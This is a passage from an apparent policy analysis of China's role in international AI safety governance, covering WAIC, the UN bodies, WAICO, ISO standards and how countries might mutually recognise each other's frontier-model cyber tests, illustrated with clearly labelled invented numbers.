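By signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, China agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. It signed a month after the first IDAIS meeting and ten months before TC260's first framework mentioned loss of control.

Later summits paid less attention to safety. Yao Xu (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how the Paris summit of 2025 and the Indian summit of 2026 turned towards development, innovation and investment. Britain and the United States also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. To observers in Shanghai, Western governments can seem to have abandoned the subject just as Chinese leaders were taking it up.

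In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a 13-point road map. According to Concordia AI, its safety proposals include shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. But the plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

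In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in the conference's nine-year history. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists safety as one of four themes. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and warned of "inherent and secondary risks". The Chinese terms he used, 内生 (inherent) and 衍生 (secondary), also name two of the three risk classes in TC260's framework.

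Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) in connection with AI. The ministry's English summary keeps the phrase "always under human control" but leaves out "loss of control". Arcesati cautions that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI the way safety researchers do.

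Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the change is real but modest. In the same forum, she says leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and she links its new prominence to the progress of Chinese models. A country close to the AI frontier has to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. The policy could still be sincere, but this motive suggests that Beijing's interest could fade if safety stopped bringing it influence.

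American officials would struggle to endorse Xi's whole passage on safety because in it he also asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, China's standard complaint about the chip controls. A joint text could keep the request for human control and emergency response and leave out the complaint, as the two governments did in their September statements.

The conference's closing document shows a small change in what China means by recognition. The Action Plan had proposed mutual recognition of safety *testing*. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) instead proposes mutual recognition of *standards*, partly to lower the cost of cooperation. Two countries can accept each other's standards for labelling AI images without trusting each other's tests for biological-weapons risks. The statement calls on leading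 AI companies everywhere to develop frontier models with prudence and install "necessary guardrails", but it sets no level of risk at which they should stop.

### The United Nations

The UN established two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can set rules for companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and considered the panel's preliminary findings.

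AI Safety in China reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu endorsed both on China's behalf in September 2025 and said that China's proposed AI organisation could complement them. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

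His statement rules out a UN regulator more clearly than it rules out shared scientific work. Washington could accept a common test but refuse to let the UN decide who passes. Graylin and colleagues found some Chinese interest in a more ambitious arrangement. Several people at WAIC volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. They were speaking only for themselves. The analogy is also imperfect, because the agency's inspectors count nuclear material, which is much harder to copy than an AI model.

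The Geneva meeting also showed that governments and non-governmental groups had different priorities. Among more than 1,500 submissions, most of those from non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building, meaning the skills, data and computing power to use AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to help pay for these. If the UN process follows the wishes of its member governments, it may therefore produce training programmes long before it produces a test for loss of control over AI.

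### WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the most formal of the new bodies. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and by early November it had 38 founding members. Caixin Global (2026) describes the organisation as independent of the UN system. China was the first to approve the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

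SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 WAICO members as of early August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but neither the United States nor any EU country. A Council makes decisions and can admit observers and set up working groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

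WAICO has three priorities:

1. building AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges;
2. matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it;
3. supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

The organisation's general aims include reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, but its priorities do not include testing frontier models or setting limits on them. China has backed the first priority by promising 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and its October draft would ease technology exports for some joint work among members.

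#### A rival bloc?

American officials see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities. The draft rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" and states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An unnamed US official questioned how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

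The letter names neither China nor WAICO, and it had not been sent when The Next Web published *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would stifle AI progress and benefit nobody.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China supports part of the American reading. She told DigiChina that WAICO is a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She also thinks the offer appeals to countries that cannot afford the best American models. Graylin takes a middle position, arguing that China intends WAICO to be a rival institution but that in practice it works as a development programme.

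For safety standards, WAICO's activities matter more at present. Its programme would not stop any member from using a British or American test. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya belong to WAICO and also nominated experts for the International AI Safety Report. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, hosted the meeting where Chinese and American researchers agreed on their priorities. But either side could start treating such work as a test of loyalty. The American letter refers to membership, which would not obviously cover a scientific meeting, but cautious officials might stay away anyway.

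#### The Chinese case for including developing countries

Chinese officials and scholars argue that countries should have a say in rules that will affect them. Yao Xu warns that without effective cooperation, developing countries may remain suppliers of data, customers and "rule adopters" while a few countries and companies keep control of computing power, models and standards. Guterres made a similar argument in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

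Safety is another reason to include more countries, because open-weight models can cause harm wherever someone runs them, including in countries that have no specialists to test them. The November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, co-led by Zeng Yi, noted that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border tests of frontier models. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposed shared testing tools and early warnings through the UN. Wider participation could also improve the tests. The Singapore contributors want safety tests in many more languages, and researchers in Nairobi or Jakarta are better placed to write some of them than researchers in Beijing or San Francisco.

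The main objection is that broad agreement takes time and may weaken the result. Most governments in Geneva wanted capacity building first, and any country can veto a rule that needs everyone's consent. China's actions are also hard to reconcile with its argument. It joined the other BRICS countries, which include Russia, India and Brazil, in declaring that AI governance should centre on the UN and avoid duplication, but then founded WAICO outside the UN. Ma's claim that WAICO complements the UN will be easier to judge once WAICO has a work programme.

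### Technical committees and shared definitions

Engineers from rival countries routinely work on the same documents in technical standards committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. China is a full voting member through its national standards body and hosted the committee's first plenary meeting in 2018. An American organisation, ANSI, runs the secretariat. China's Action Plan called for faster work on AI standards through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

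SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. An auditor can certify that a company follows the standard without checking whether its model can write malware, so the standard is useful as a common basis for company procedures but much less useful as a safety test. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, while TC260 has revised its framework every year.

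These standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments can depart from those standards for reasons such as national security, which the United States and China would both probably invoke for tests of AI models' hacking ability.

Even a voluntary standard needs terms that everyone understands the same way. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre CISS have worked on shared terms since 2019, in a Track II project started by Fu Ying and the retired US general John Allen. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that the group usually met twice a year, even when US-China relations were at their worst, and held its in-person meetings in third countries. It invited official observers and sent summaries to both governments.

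The project concentrated on military AI. A working group on terminology agreed on 25 terms, but the two sides still differed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person, and intelligence is how well it handles difficult or unfamiliar problems. A simple landmine, for example, acts without a human decision but is not intelligent.

The distinction between autonomy and intelligence affects what a rule covers. A limit on autonomous weapons could cover a landmine but not a chatbot, while a limit based on intelligence would do the reverse. Civilian standards have the same problem. TC260 grades AI systems partly by their intelligence, while an American tester who measured how long an agent could work without supervision might be measuring something else. Xiao and Zhu suggest classifying weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence,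 which would let the two sides compare systems before they agree on definitions.

### How mutual recognition would work

Whether one country can accept another's safety test depends on the details of the test. Suppose that Country A and Country B both examine the same open-weight model to see how much it helps with cyberattacks. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

Country B sets tasks in which the model must break into a network of several defended machines. It leaves the model's safeguards on, allows five attempts at each task, and restricts any model that solves more than 30% of the tasks. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, it can be expected to solve 1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵, or about 23%, of the tasks, so Country B allows its release.

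Country A uses the same method except for one change at a time:

| Country A's change | Country A's result | Country B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, with one machine and a known flaw (20% success per attempt) | 67%: restrict | 23%: release |
| 20 attempts at each task instead of five | 64%: restrict | 23%: release |
| Safeguards removed first (10% success per attempt) | 41%: restrict | 23%: release |
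| Restriction above 20% instead of 30% | 23%: restrict | 23%: release |

Both countries tested honestly in every row. Country A's extra attempts make sense if criminals can try again cheaply, but not if the first failure would alert the defenders. Removing the safeguards makes sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove them too. In practice, some tasks may be impossible for the model however often it tries, so extra attempts would usually raise the score by less than in this example.

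Real tests show similar differences. In PACEbench, models solved some tasks involving a single security flaw but did much worse on networks of several machines. Casper and Mindermann warn that results may depend substantially on how testers set up an AI system, including its tools and memory, and say that test reports should document the setup.

To use each other's results, the two countries would need to share:

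- the exact version of the model, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the kinds of task, with some examples, and what counts as solving one;
- the number of attempts, the time and computing power allowed, and the tools available;
- the score for each type of task, with its margin of error;
- the threshold and the reasons for it;
- records of some test runs, so that the other side can look for mistakes or signs that the model recognised the test.

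Secrecy would also limit what the two countries could exchange. Neither could publish all its test tasks, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Details of unrepaired software flaws would be dangerous to share, and governments would not reveal their own hacking tools or the weak points of their power grids. Developers of closed models would refuse to hand over the weights, so outside testers would have to work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises.

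Countries could reduce the problem by recognising each other's scores instead of each other's verdicts. In the last row of the table, Country A could accept Country B's 23% and still restrict the model under its own 20% limit. The countries would have to agree on how to measure hacking ability but not on how much risk to accept. According to Graylin and colleagues, a speaker at a WAIC session on AGI made the related argument that countries can cooperate through shared terms and procedures without adopting the same law. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were adversaries.

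Recognition would also have to cover one subject at a time. CAICT has found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods, but foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's 2026 benchmark already puts frontier safety and content under separate headings, which would make it easier to recognise tests by subject.

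The two sides would still need a reason to believe each other's figures. They could first test an older open-weight model that both can run, and investigate any large difference in results before moving on to newer models. Each could then repeat a random sample of the other's tests, perhaps in a third country such as Singapore. Chinese participants at WAIC told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honour an agreement. Spot checks would give both countries a way to detect cheating, and if either found any, it could stop accepting the other's results without leaving a treaty.
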